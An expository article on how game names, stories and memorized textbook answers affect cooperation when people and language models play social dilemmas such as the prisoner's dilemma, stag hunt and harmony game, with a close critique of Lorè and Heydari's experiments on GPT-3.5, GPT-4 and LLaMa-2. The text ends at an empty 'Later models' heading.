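# Framing effects and memorized game theory in language-model social dilemma experiments

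## The games, their textbook answers, and what a change of wording should do

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Researchers have studied these dilemmas since 1950 by having people play small games for points or money. More recently, they have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. The experimenter describes a game in words, lists the payoffs for each combination of choices, and asks the model for its move. A model that often picks the cooperative action may seem disposed to cooperate.

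Two problems complicate that conclusion. Models often choose differently when the experimenter renames the game, relabels the actions or adds a story. The solution to the best known of these games also appears many times in any large model's training data, so a sensible-looking move may come from memory. To separate these influences, one first has to know which moves the payoffs alone would justify.

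### A prisoner's dilemma, worked through

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

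Without the story, there are two players, Row and Column, and each either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). Four payoffs describe everything. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S. The most common choice of numbers is 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives the following table, with Row's points first in each cell:

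| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists call defecting the dominant action. It is dominant for Column too, who faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

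Row can choose by looking only at its own payoffs, without guessing what Column will do or whether Column is clever or kind. A change of wording that leaves those payoffs the same should therefore not change Row's choice.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either one gains 2 points by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 point by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

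This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) used payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, which also make a prisoner's dilemma.

### The same numbers in a different order

Whether a player should cooperate depends on two comparisons. T against R settles the better reply to a cooperator, and P against S settles the better reply to a defector. Each comparison can go either way, which makes four games. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) draws them as the four quadrants of a plane. One can build all of them from 5, 3, 1 and 0 by swapping T with R, or P with S, or both:

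| Game | Payoffs, highest first | Better reply to a cooperator | Better reply to a defector | Equilibria without randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | T = 5, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | R = 5, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
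| Harmony game | R = 5, T = 3, S = 1, P = 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) retells the story that gives Snowdrift its name, in which two drivers are stuck in the same snow. Each driver would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is the better choice for a hunter who trusts the partner to do the same.

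In Stag Hunt and Snowdrift no action is dominant, so a player's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do. With the numbers in the table, a stag hunter who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects 5*p* points from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one third. In Snowdrift, it has the higher expected payoff when *p* is below one third. These thresholds depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of Stag Hunt, the payoffs are 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the partner does, and 0 for hunting stag alone, which raises the threshold for cooperating to three quarters.

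The harmony game poses no dilemma, because cooperating scores higher whatever the other player does, just as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, call it the Prisoner's Delight and describe it as an "anti-dilemma", because cooperating is best for both the single player and the pair. A player who defects has either misread the payoffs or wants something other than points. The harmony game is the most useful of the four for studying memorized answers, since its written description can be almost identical to that of a prisoner's dilemma.

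### Two textbook answers

In introductions to game theory, the standard answer to a prisoner's dilemma played once is to defect. For a repeated game, in which the same partners play several rounds and see each other's past moves, the popular lesson is to start by cooperating and then reciprocate. This lesson goes back to the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It also won a second tournament, although all sixty-three entrants had seen the results of the first.

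That lesson holds less generally than the theorem about the one-shot game, because no strategy does best against every population of opponents. For example, always defecting does best against partners who never look at past moves. In a close replication of Axelrod's tournament about twenty years after his book, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

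If both players know which round is the last, theory again predicts defection. Nothing they do in that round can affect later play, so each defects. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit, and they defect there as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. People seldom play like this until the final few rounds. When players don't know which round will be last, whether reciprocity is worthwhile depends on the payoffs and on how likely another round is.

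A model that repeats what it has read can therefore err in either direction. If it mistakes a harmony game for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it may defect and earn 3 points where cooperating would have earned 5, or 0 where cooperating would have earned 1. In a true one-shot dilemma, it may cooperate, as tit-for-tat does on its first move, although there is no second round. The cooperation rate alone does not show which of these has happened, or whether the model worked anything out. In the experiments of Georgousis and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 played sixteen rounds against copies of themselves and earned 4 points in every round, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would produce the same record, as would two players who always cooperate.

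### Changing the words and changing the payoffs

The frame of a game is the name, story and wording an experimenter uses to present it, as distinct from its payoffs. A label is the word or letter that stands for an action, such as "cooperate", "defect", X or Y.

A payoff-preserving change alters the wording, labels or order of the options but not the payoffs. If an experimenter calls cooperation X and defection Y, lists Y first, and presents the game as an investment exercise, two players who both choose X still get 3 points each, and Y is still dominant. *Strong isomorphism in Marinatto-Weber type quantum games* (2017), though about a quite different kind of game, states the general result. If the players and actions of two games can be matched so that every combination of actions gives the same payoffs in both, the Nash equilibria of one game correspond exactly to those of the other.

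A payoff-changing variant keeps the familiar wording but alters the payoffs so that a different action is best. In the example, swapping T with R and P with S turns the dilemma into a harmony game, though the story can still be about prisoners and confessions. New numbers alone are not enough, since raising T, R, P and S from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 4, 2 and 1 leaves defection dominant.

Georgousis and colleagues made both kinds of change. In one version they kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "stag" and "hare", the labels from another famous game, the Stag Hunt. In another they used the Stag Hunt's payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, went further and altered a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation was the dominant action.

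A player who acts on payoffs should make the same choices when only the wording changes, and should switch when the incentives change enough to give another action a higher payoff.

The theory of choice has long required that different descriptions of the same problem lead to the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called this requirement invariance. They considered it essential to any theory of rational choice, along with the rule that one should take a dominant option, and showed that people violate both. In one example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading either how many patients out of a hundred survive each treatment or how many die. The statistics were the same, yet 18 per cent preferred radiation when they read about survival and 44 per cent when they read about deaths. Experienced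 physicians were no less susceptible than patients. People also cooperate more or less in a prisoner's dilemma depending on what the experimenter calls it. A model that changes its move with the wording therefore violates a standard of rational choice, but so do people.

Giving the same answer under every rewording is weak evidence that a player is responding to the payoffs. A program that always prints "defect" would pass that test, and it would still defect in the harmony game, where defecting loses points. The test therefore needs altered payoffs as well. Switching to cooperation when the payoffs change is not enough evidence on its own either, because the player may be responding to something else that changed, such as a friendlier story introduced with the new payoffs.

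A change of wording can carry information about the partner. If the experimenter says that the two hunters in a Stag Hunt are old friends, a player may reasonably raise its estimate that the other will hunt stag, which can make cooperation the better choice. Such a switch is not evidence that the player ignored the payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, beliefs about the partner cannot justify a switch, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. One-shot games with a dominant action are therefore the cleanest test of whether a player's choice stays stable when the wording changes.

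The other complication is that a player may care about more than its own points. A player might want the two players' total to be as high as possible. In the dilemma above, mutual cooperation yields 6 points in total, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so this player cooperates whatever the other does. It also cooperates in the harmony game, so it makes the same choice in both games even though it has read every number correctly. An experimenter can rule this out by telling the model to maximize its own points. Without such an instruction, steady cooperation is hard to interpret.

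### Contamination and recitation

Researchers use "contamination" in several senses, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition. In the narrow sense, it means that a model's training text included test questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, adds that approximate copies of test questions can raise scores almost as much as exact ones. A broader sense is more useful for experiments with games, so here contamination means that a model's training data includes a test, its analysis or its known results.

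Some contamination is almost certain for the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Google Scholar search for the game's name in 2025 returned 62,000 results. The payoffs are familiar too, since Bin Tareaf's standard version of the game in 2026 used the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 as Axelrod's 1984 book.

A model recites when it gives the textbook answer to a game it recognizes without working it out from the stated payoffs. The term comes from work on puzzles. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a phrase in simple problems so that the usual method no longer applied. In one problem, two cars set out from cities 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other, and the task is to find when they meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so the right answer is that they never meet. OpenAI's o1, a leading model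 at the time, scored 86 out of 100 on the original text problems and 30 on the altered ones.

Newer models have shown the same weakness. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models thirty well-known riddles and thirty look-alikes with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the look-alike he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. The models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the look-alikes. Human participants got 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. The more closely a model had memorized a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version, which is hard to explain unless some of the answers came from memory.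 All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment does not show how they would have done with time to work through the question. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the look-alikes at face value.

Recalling a theorem is not a fault if it is applied correctly. A student who recognizes a prisoner's dilemma, checks that T exceeds R and that P exceeds S, and then answers "defect" because defection is dominant has reasoned well. A student who recites "defect" without checking gives the same answer on the standard payoffs, but is wrong on harmony payoffs, where cooperation is dominant. Likewise, contamination does not prove recitation, because a model may have been trained on many discussions of the game and still use the payoffs in the prompt.

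Some of the agents that researchers compare with language models were never trained on text. In a gridworld dilemma, agents move and act on a grid over many steps, and they usually learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, two agents might share a patch of apples that grows back only if neither picks too many. The agents see no title, story or button labeled "cooperate", and the researchers decide which patterns of movement count as cooperation. Renaming the game therefore has no effect on these agents, and they have no memorized text, such as Axelrod's work, to draw on. They can still carry habits learned in training into situations where those habits no longer earn rewards.

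## The Wall Street Game and the Community Game: renaming a dilemma for people

In 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch showed that instructions could make people more or less cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma. He told some players to think of themselves as partners who cared about each other's welfare, and others that their only motive should be to win as much money as they could. Later experimenters influenced cooperation with subtler wording. As Mollerstrom recounts in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013), people cooperated more when the experimenter presented the game as an international negotiation than as a business transaction. The smallest such change is to change only the game's name.

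### Students, pilots and the people who knew them

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on renaming a dilemma. In the first study, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. For half, it was called the Wall Street Game, and for the other half, the Community Game. In the second, 40 Israeli trainee pilots played in Hebrew, and the names were the Bursa (stock exchange) Game and the Kommuna Game.

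According to *Paper* (2012), a blogger's reading notes on the article, first-round cooperation in both studies was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. Cooperation fell in later rounds as players responded to defection by defecting themselves, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

The researchers also tested whether a player's reputation predicted the first move. They asked dormitory resident assistants about the Stanford students and flight instructors about the pilots. Players with a reputation for cooperating were no more likely to cooperate than the others. The forecasters also underestimated the effect of the name. By the blogger's account, their predictions moved by only 15 to 20 points even when the researchers pointed out the name change. Mollerstrom reports that the flight instructors expected about the same amount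 of cooperation under either name, and that students who had not played did not foresee the large difference either.

The trainee pilots expected more cooperation from one another in the Kommuna Game. This suggests that the name influenced their choices by changing their expectations, but the reverse is also possible, since players who feel cooperative may assume that others do too. Because the game had seven rounds, even a selfish player might have cooperated in the first to encourage the partner to cooperate in the second, so the first move is weak evidence of what a player wanted. With only 20 to 24 players under each name, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

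### What people want and what they expect

The game's name could change what players want. The word "community" might make a player care more about the other person's earnings or feel a stronger duty to cooperate. Or the name might change only what the player expects the other person to do.

The second explanation works only if the player cares about more than their own money, because defection is dominant for anyone who does not. For example, in a Stockholm experiment that Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar published in 2012, two cooperators got 50 Swedish kronor each (a little under $7), and two defectors got 20 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 5.

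Suppose first that a player values each krona the partner receives at some fraction of a krona of her own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs her 30 kronor and gives the partner 45 more. If the partner defects, it costs her 15 and gives the partner 60 more. She therefore prefers to cooperate in both cases if the fraction is above two thirds, and to defect in both if it is below one quarter. If the word "community" raises the fraction from one tenth to seven tenths, she switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever she expects the partner to do.

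Now suppose that she dislikes coming out ahead, and each krona of her lead bothers her as much as losing 0.6 of a krona. If she defects against a cooperator, she gets 80 kronor and finishes 75 ahead, so the outcome is worth only 35 to her (80 minus 45). The other outcomes are still worth their cash value, because in those she is level or behind. She now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (50 rather than 35) and defect against a defector (20 rather than 5). These are the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt, although the cash payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

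When two such players meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in any Stag Hunt. With these numbers, she should cooperate if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate. If the name "Community Game" raises her estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 per cent, she switches from defecting to cooperating, though her preferences haven't changed. Both players can use the name as a hint about which equilibrium to aim for, and each knows that the other has seen it.

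### Taking away the need to guess

The Stockholm economists separated the two explanations by varying how much a player had to guess about the partner. In their first experiment, 448 first-year economics students at two Stockholm colleges each played once, for money, with an anonymous partner in another room. They chose between options marked only A and B, and their instructions differed only in whether the game was called the "Stock Market Game" or the "Community Game". In the Stock Market Game 26.4 per cent cooperated, compared with 44.9 per cent in the Community Game. The name therefore also affects cooperation in a one-shot game with real money and a much larger sample, though the effect is smaller than in the earlier studies.

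Some of the 448 students had a partner who knew nothing about the game. A computer chose for the partner, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same name. Of these students, 26.8 per cent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 per cent in the Community Game, a difference well within what chance would produce.

The word "community" was still in the instructions but did not raise cooperation, which counts against the idea that the word simply makes people want to cooperate. The result also counts against the simplest account based on expectations. The computer copied real players, so a student who expected more cooperation in the Community Game had reason to expect it from the computer as well. Mollerstrom and her co-authors prefer a model in which people are generous only toward partners they believe to be generous. Cooperation is a sign of goodwill only when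 the partner chooses it, because a computer may cooperate on behalf of an egoist.

The economists had first suspected that people cooperated in the Community Game to look good to their partner. They tested this in a second experiment in 2008 with 137 decision-makers. The partner was again passive, but now knew the rules and saw what the decision-maker chose. If people had been trying to make a good impression, the effect of the name should have returned. It did not, and cooperation was, if anything, slightly lower in the Community Game.

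The third experiment, in 2009, had 272 students play in turn. The second mover said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first mover would do. If the name changes what people want, second movers should return cooperation more often in the Community Game. They returned it almost equally often under both names (p = 0.48), and their responses to defection did not differ significantly either.

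First movers did not respond to the name either, as the expectations account also predicts. If the second mover has the Stag Hunt preferences described above, they will answer cooperation with cooperation. A first mover who knows this does best to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then the only sensible outcome, so players no longer need the name to choose between two equilibria.

This is good evidence for expectations, though less strong than it appears. Each comparison in the third experiment rests on about 68 people per name, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone undetected. The second and third experiments used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics. In the first experiment, the name raised cooperation at that school from 20.7 to 34.6 per cent, which just missed significance (p = 0.052). Mollerstrom also acknowledges that the financial crisis, which came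 between the first and third experiments, may have changed what students associated with the stock market. She would like to see a single study in which some pairs move simultaneously and others in turn.

### Later tests

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The person dividing doesn't need to predict anything, so a frame that works only through expectations should have no effect. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, tested this with 298 people in Cologne. They changed the direction of the transfer and kept the names the same. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 100 tokens and could send some to the partner, who received double. In the other, each player could take tokens from the partner's account, and the experimenters doubled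 whatever remained there. A player who sends 40 tokens in the first version or takes 60 in the second has 60 tokens from that decision, and the partner gets 80.

Cooperation was more than twice as high when players gave as when they took, and players also expected more cooperation from others. In the dictator game, behaviour and expectations did not differ significantly between the two versions, which fits the Stockholm results. However, players stated their expectations after choosing, and Goerg and colleagues point out that people may assume others act as they do. The experiment therefore shows that choices and expectations are related, but not which influences the other.

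A name can also have the opposite effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that, in a repeated game in which players contributed in turn, contributions were higher under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' expectations. Mollerstrom mentions another experiment in which a community label failed to raise contributions, apparently because the participants had a low opinion of their own community. These results are easier to explain if people use the name to predict what the others will do than if the word itself makes them kinder.

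In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020) reached a different conclusion, based on two studies with 1,615 participants. They asked players how much they saw a conflict of interests in the game, where what was good for one player was bad for the other. This perception statistically accounted for the link between the game's name and players' choices, whereas expectations and preferences did not. When the researchers changed the perceived conflict independently of the name, cooperation changed as well. People may see the same payoffs and form different ideas of what kind of situation they are in. This is the most serious challenge to the Stockholm interpretation, because it adds a cause that the Stockholm experiments did not measure.

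The effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Columbus and colleagues found it when players had only two options, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate. In *Gender differences in social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) found that women responded strongly to the frame in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and men did not, although the Stanford students who responded to the name "Wall Street" were all men.

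The clearest failed replication concerns a related effect. In 2003 Kay and Ross had 56 people read words about cooperation or competition before considering a prisoner's dilemma, and reported that the words affected what people said they would do. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin repeated the experiment with 346 students in Argentina (*Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2018) and found no effect on what the students intended to do or expected of others. They had to reconstruct some of the original materials, which no longer existed. Their result casts doubt on the idea that incidental words put people in a cooperative mood, but not on the effect of a game's name, because the name is part of the game and a player can expect the partner to have read it.

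Removing the name does not give a neutral baseline either, because people who read an abstract description may supply a frame of their own. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that in public goods games, where members of a group contribute to a common fund, these frames can affect behavior about as much as a label the experimenter provides. Goerg and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Engel and Rand in which people given a neutral description behaved much like people given a cooperative one. A difference in behavior between the "Wall Street" and "Community" games may therefore come mostly from one of the two names.

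### Whether it is irrational to respond to a name

Invariance requires a player who wants only their own money and plays once to make the same choice in the Wall Street Game and the Community Game. But many people care how the other person fares or whether that person means well. For them, the right move depends on what the partner is likely to do, and the game's name is evidence about that. The player in the example above, who switches when her estimate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, has read every payoff correctly, and her preferences are consistent.

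If people cooperate more in the Community Game, as they did in the first Stockholm experiment, a player who expects more cooperation there is right. A player who switches because one name makes the conflict of interests seem sharper is harder to defend, because the payoffs, and so the actual conflict, are the same under both names. Both kinds of player produce the same cooperation rates. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask players what they expect or show them their partner's move before they choose. Experimenters can do either with a language model too.

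## Four games in five stories: the experiment of Lorè and Heydari

The Wall Street and Community experiments kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the game's name. To compare the influence of payoffs and words, an experimenter has to vary both. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari of Northeastern University did this in 2023, in the first systematic test of the question on language models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four games, each set in five stories. All three models are long superseded, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they are still useful for judging what this kind of experiment can establish.

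### Twenty combinations

Each prompt had two parts. Lorè and Heydari put the story in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions for a model. The model played one of five roles:

- a delegate at a summit between two nations
- a chief executive about to meet the head of another firm
- an industry leader choosing an environmental policy
- an employee competing with a colleague for promotion
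- one of two friends choosing a code of conduct

In every story, the players meet once, cannot communicate beforehand, and choose between options marked C and D. The user prompt, which normally holds a person's question to a chatbot, contained the payoffs and an instruction to aim for the highest possible score.

All four games use the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10:

| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
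| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmony game | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

T and R always differ by five points, but P and S differ by only one. A player who chooses the wrong move therefore loses much more against a cooperator than against a defector.

The researchers ran each of the twenty combinations 300 times with each model, collecting 6,000 decisions per model. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.8, so the same prompt could produce different answers. They instructed the models to think step by step but to answer with exactly one letter, which left almost no room to compare the payoffs in writing before choosing.

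### What the models chose

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the cooperation rates for the business and friends stories off the published charts. The percentages are therefore approximate:

| Game | GPT-3.5, business / friends | GPT-4, business / friends | LLaMa-2, business / friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 / 32 | 0 / 99 | 3 / 91 |
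| Snowdrift | 13 / 34 | 0 / 99 | 14 / 93 |
| Stag Hunt | 17 / 34 | 82 / 100 | 57 / 100 |
| Harmony game | 19 / 43 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 100 |

GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the harmony game, where defecting always loses points. It cooperated more when the story was about friends or diplomats than when it was about business, but changing the game often made no measurable difference. Lorè and Heydari suggest that the model's defections in the harmony game might be spiteful, meaning that it prefers its partner to lose. However, its explanation for one such choice treated 2 points as more than 3, which suggests a simpler cause.

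GPT-4 was far more consistent. Outside the friends story, it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, where T is 10, and mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and the harmony game, where R is 10. Lorè and Heydari conclude that it sorted the games into two groups by whether R exceeds T, and missed the finer differences between them. They argue that a perfectly rational player would play each of the four games differently.

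That standard is too strict for these payoffs. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then earns an average of 3.5 points and defecting earns 6.5. The averages are 4 and 6 in Snowdrift, 6 and 4 in Stag Hunt, and 6.5 and 3.5 in the harmony game. This player should defect in the first two games and cooperate in the other two, much as GPT-4 did. The same choices are best for any player who puts the chance of cooperation above one sixth. Even the equilibria in which players randomize don't distinguish Stag Hunt from Snowdrift, since each player cooperates with probability one sixth in both games.

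GPT-4 would have produced the same pattern without weighing any of this if it had picked whichever letter could earn 10 points. A Stag Hunt with R = 10, T = 9, P = 6 and S = 1 would separate the two explanations. Cooperating is still the only way to earn 10 points in that game, but a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 5.5 points from cooperating and 7.5 from defecting.

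LLaMa-2 distinguished between more of the games. In the stories about business, diplomacy and rival colleagues, it cooperated at a different rate in each game, least in the prisoner's dilemma and most in the harmony game. Lorè and Heydari take this as a sign of finer strategic understanding, though they note that it sometimes chose the dominated action in both games. In the friends story, it cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time in every game.

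The friends story raised cooperation in every game and every model, except where GPT-4 was already cooperating every time. People also cooperate more with friends. Nanni, in *Prompt Sensitivity to Context in LLM Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, cites an experiment by Suneja and Das in which cooperation rose from 28 per cent with strangers to almost 80 per cent with friends. GPT-4 shifted further in the prisoner's dilemma, from never cooperating to almost always cooperating.

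The friends story raised GPT-3.5's cooperation by 17 to 24 percentage points, compared with 99 points for GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, which complicates the description of GPT-3.5 as the model most sensitive to context. GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the payoffs, but not strongly to either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues likewise rate it the most stable of the three models across the two stories, and attribute this to how seldom it cooperated in either.

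### Dominance analysis

Lorè and Heydari compared the influence of games and stories using dominance analysis, a statistical method unrelated to dominant actions. They began with a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of cooperation from nine yes-or-no variables, one for each game and one for each story. Its fit ranges from 0, if the variables don't help predict choices, to 1, if they predict every choice.

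The analyst then repeats the regression with every possible subset of the nine variables. Each time a variable joins a subset, the fit improves by some amount. Averaging these improvements, first among subsets of the same size and then across sizes, gives the variable's dominance score. Luchman (2015), in *Determining subgroup difference importance with complex survey designs*, explains that the scores of all the variables add up to the fit of the full regression. Each score is therefore a share of what the regression explains. Adding up the scores that Lorè and Heydari report gives these totals:

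| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four games together | 0.010 | 0.631 | 0.225 |
| Five stories together | 0.041 | 0.246 | 0.232 |
| Full regression | 0.051 | 0.877 | 0.457 |
| Friends story alone | 0.016 | 0.161 | 0.091 |

The claim that context matters more to GPT-3.5 is based on the stories accounting for four fifths of its total. But that total is only about 0.05, so knowing the game and the story would hardly improve a prediction of its next choice over knowing only that it usually defects. GPT-3.5's largest single score is 0.016, for the friends story, while GPT-4's is 0.186, for one of the two games with a dominant action. The friends story explains about ten times as much of GPT-4's behaviour as of GPT-3.5's.

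For LLaMa-2, whether games or stories matter more depends on whether the scores are averaged or added up. Lorè and Heydari averaged the scores within each group and found that games mattered more, at 0.056 against 0.046. But there are five stories and only four games, and the stories have a slightly higher total. The average is misleading because adding a sixth story that had no effect would lower it without making the other five less influential. Luchman describes a better option, which is to treat all the variables of one kind as a single set and calculate one score for the set.

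The shares also depend on which stories the researchers included. For GPT-4, the shares of the other four stories add up to only 0.085, so without the friends story, context would have seemed to have almost no effect. With several more stories about close relationships, payoffs might have seemed to matter much less. Dominance analysis is most useful when the variables are correlated, as age and marital status are in a survey. Lorè and Heydari paired every game with every story equally often, so the plain cooperation rates already show most of what the dominance scores do.

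### A Stag Hunt under the wrong name

In a few cases, the researchers dropped the requirement to answer with a single letter and asked the models to explain their choices. GPT-4 tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma. It called a Stag Hunt between two chief executives a classic prisoner's dilemma and claimed that D was the best choice for each firm individually, which is true of a prisoner's dilemma but not of a Stag Hunt. It then noted that both firms would earn 10 points, the highest payoff available, if both chose C, reasoned that the other executive would see this too, and cooperated.

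In the version published in *Scientific Reports*, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) suggests that GPT-4 misnamed the games because the prisoner's dilemma is so common in its training data. This is a plausible case of contamination, but a model that simply recited the prisoner's dilemma answer would also have defected in the stag hunt and the harmony game. In the business story, GPT-4 cooperated in about 82 per cent of stag hunt games and all harmony games, so the payoffs in the prompt must have influenced its choice.

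A mistake by LLaMa-2 is harder to interpret. Its explanation for defecting in a harmony game compared the options in the right way but used the wrong numbers. It gave D 5 points and C only 3, whichever option the partner chose, which would make defecting dominant. The model may have reproduced the structure of the more famous prisoner's dilemma from memory, or it may just have copied the numbers badly, and one transcript is not enough to tell which.

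In the friends story, GPT-4 cooperated in a true prisoner's dilemma and gave as one of its reasons that the players would meet only once. Cooperating was the prudent choice, it wrote, because there would be no later round in which to make amends. In game theory, a single round is instead a reason to defect. Lorè and Heydari warn that such explanations may not match the process that produced the choice. The models also wrote them in response to a different prompt from the one that produced the 6,000 single-letter answers.

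### What changed along with the story

The stories differ in their goals as well as their settings, although only the setting was supposed to change. The chief executive's goal is to choose the strategy that brings the firm the largest profit. The friend's goal is to choose the code that is best for the friendship and fits the friend's own values, and to seek "the most harmonious outcome". Both friends also care about preserving the friendship, whereas the two firms are neutral toward each other.

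The points therefore represent profit in the business story and a subjective score for what benefits the friendship in the friends story. If that score already includes everything the player cares about, defecting still earns more points, and GPT-4 made a mistake by cooperating. But a reader could reasonably conclude that two friends who want harmony should also care about each other's points. A player who gave both players' points equal weight would value mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 10, a single defection at 12 and mutual defection at 6. That player would cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator, which does not appear to be what GPT-4 was doing, since it almost always cooperated. A dislike of coming out ahead of a friend would fit its choices better. Because the stories changed both the goal and the relationship, the experiment cannot show which of them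 influenced the models.

Another problem is that every combination used the letters C and D, the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", and called the partner a "coplayer". A model trained on text about these games could recognize them from the letters alone. The prompts also listed C first every time, so a preference for a letter or a position would look like a preference for an action. GPT-3.5's frequent defections in the harmony game could come from poor arithmetic, a memorized answer or a bias toward D.

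Lorè and Heydari did not test the games without a story, so it is unclear whether friendship raised cooperation above GPT-4's normal level or business lowered it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tested other models, reports that the great majority chose the equilibrium action in prisoner's dilemmas presented only as payoffs. Lorè and Heydari also used only one set of numbers for each game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate from a single payoff table may reflect the scale of the numbers, even though multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the game.

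The 300 runs do not solve these problems, because they give a precise estimate of how a model answers one particular text, whereas 300 people would each read it differently. Each story had only one wording, and a paraphrase might have produced a different rate.

### Later models

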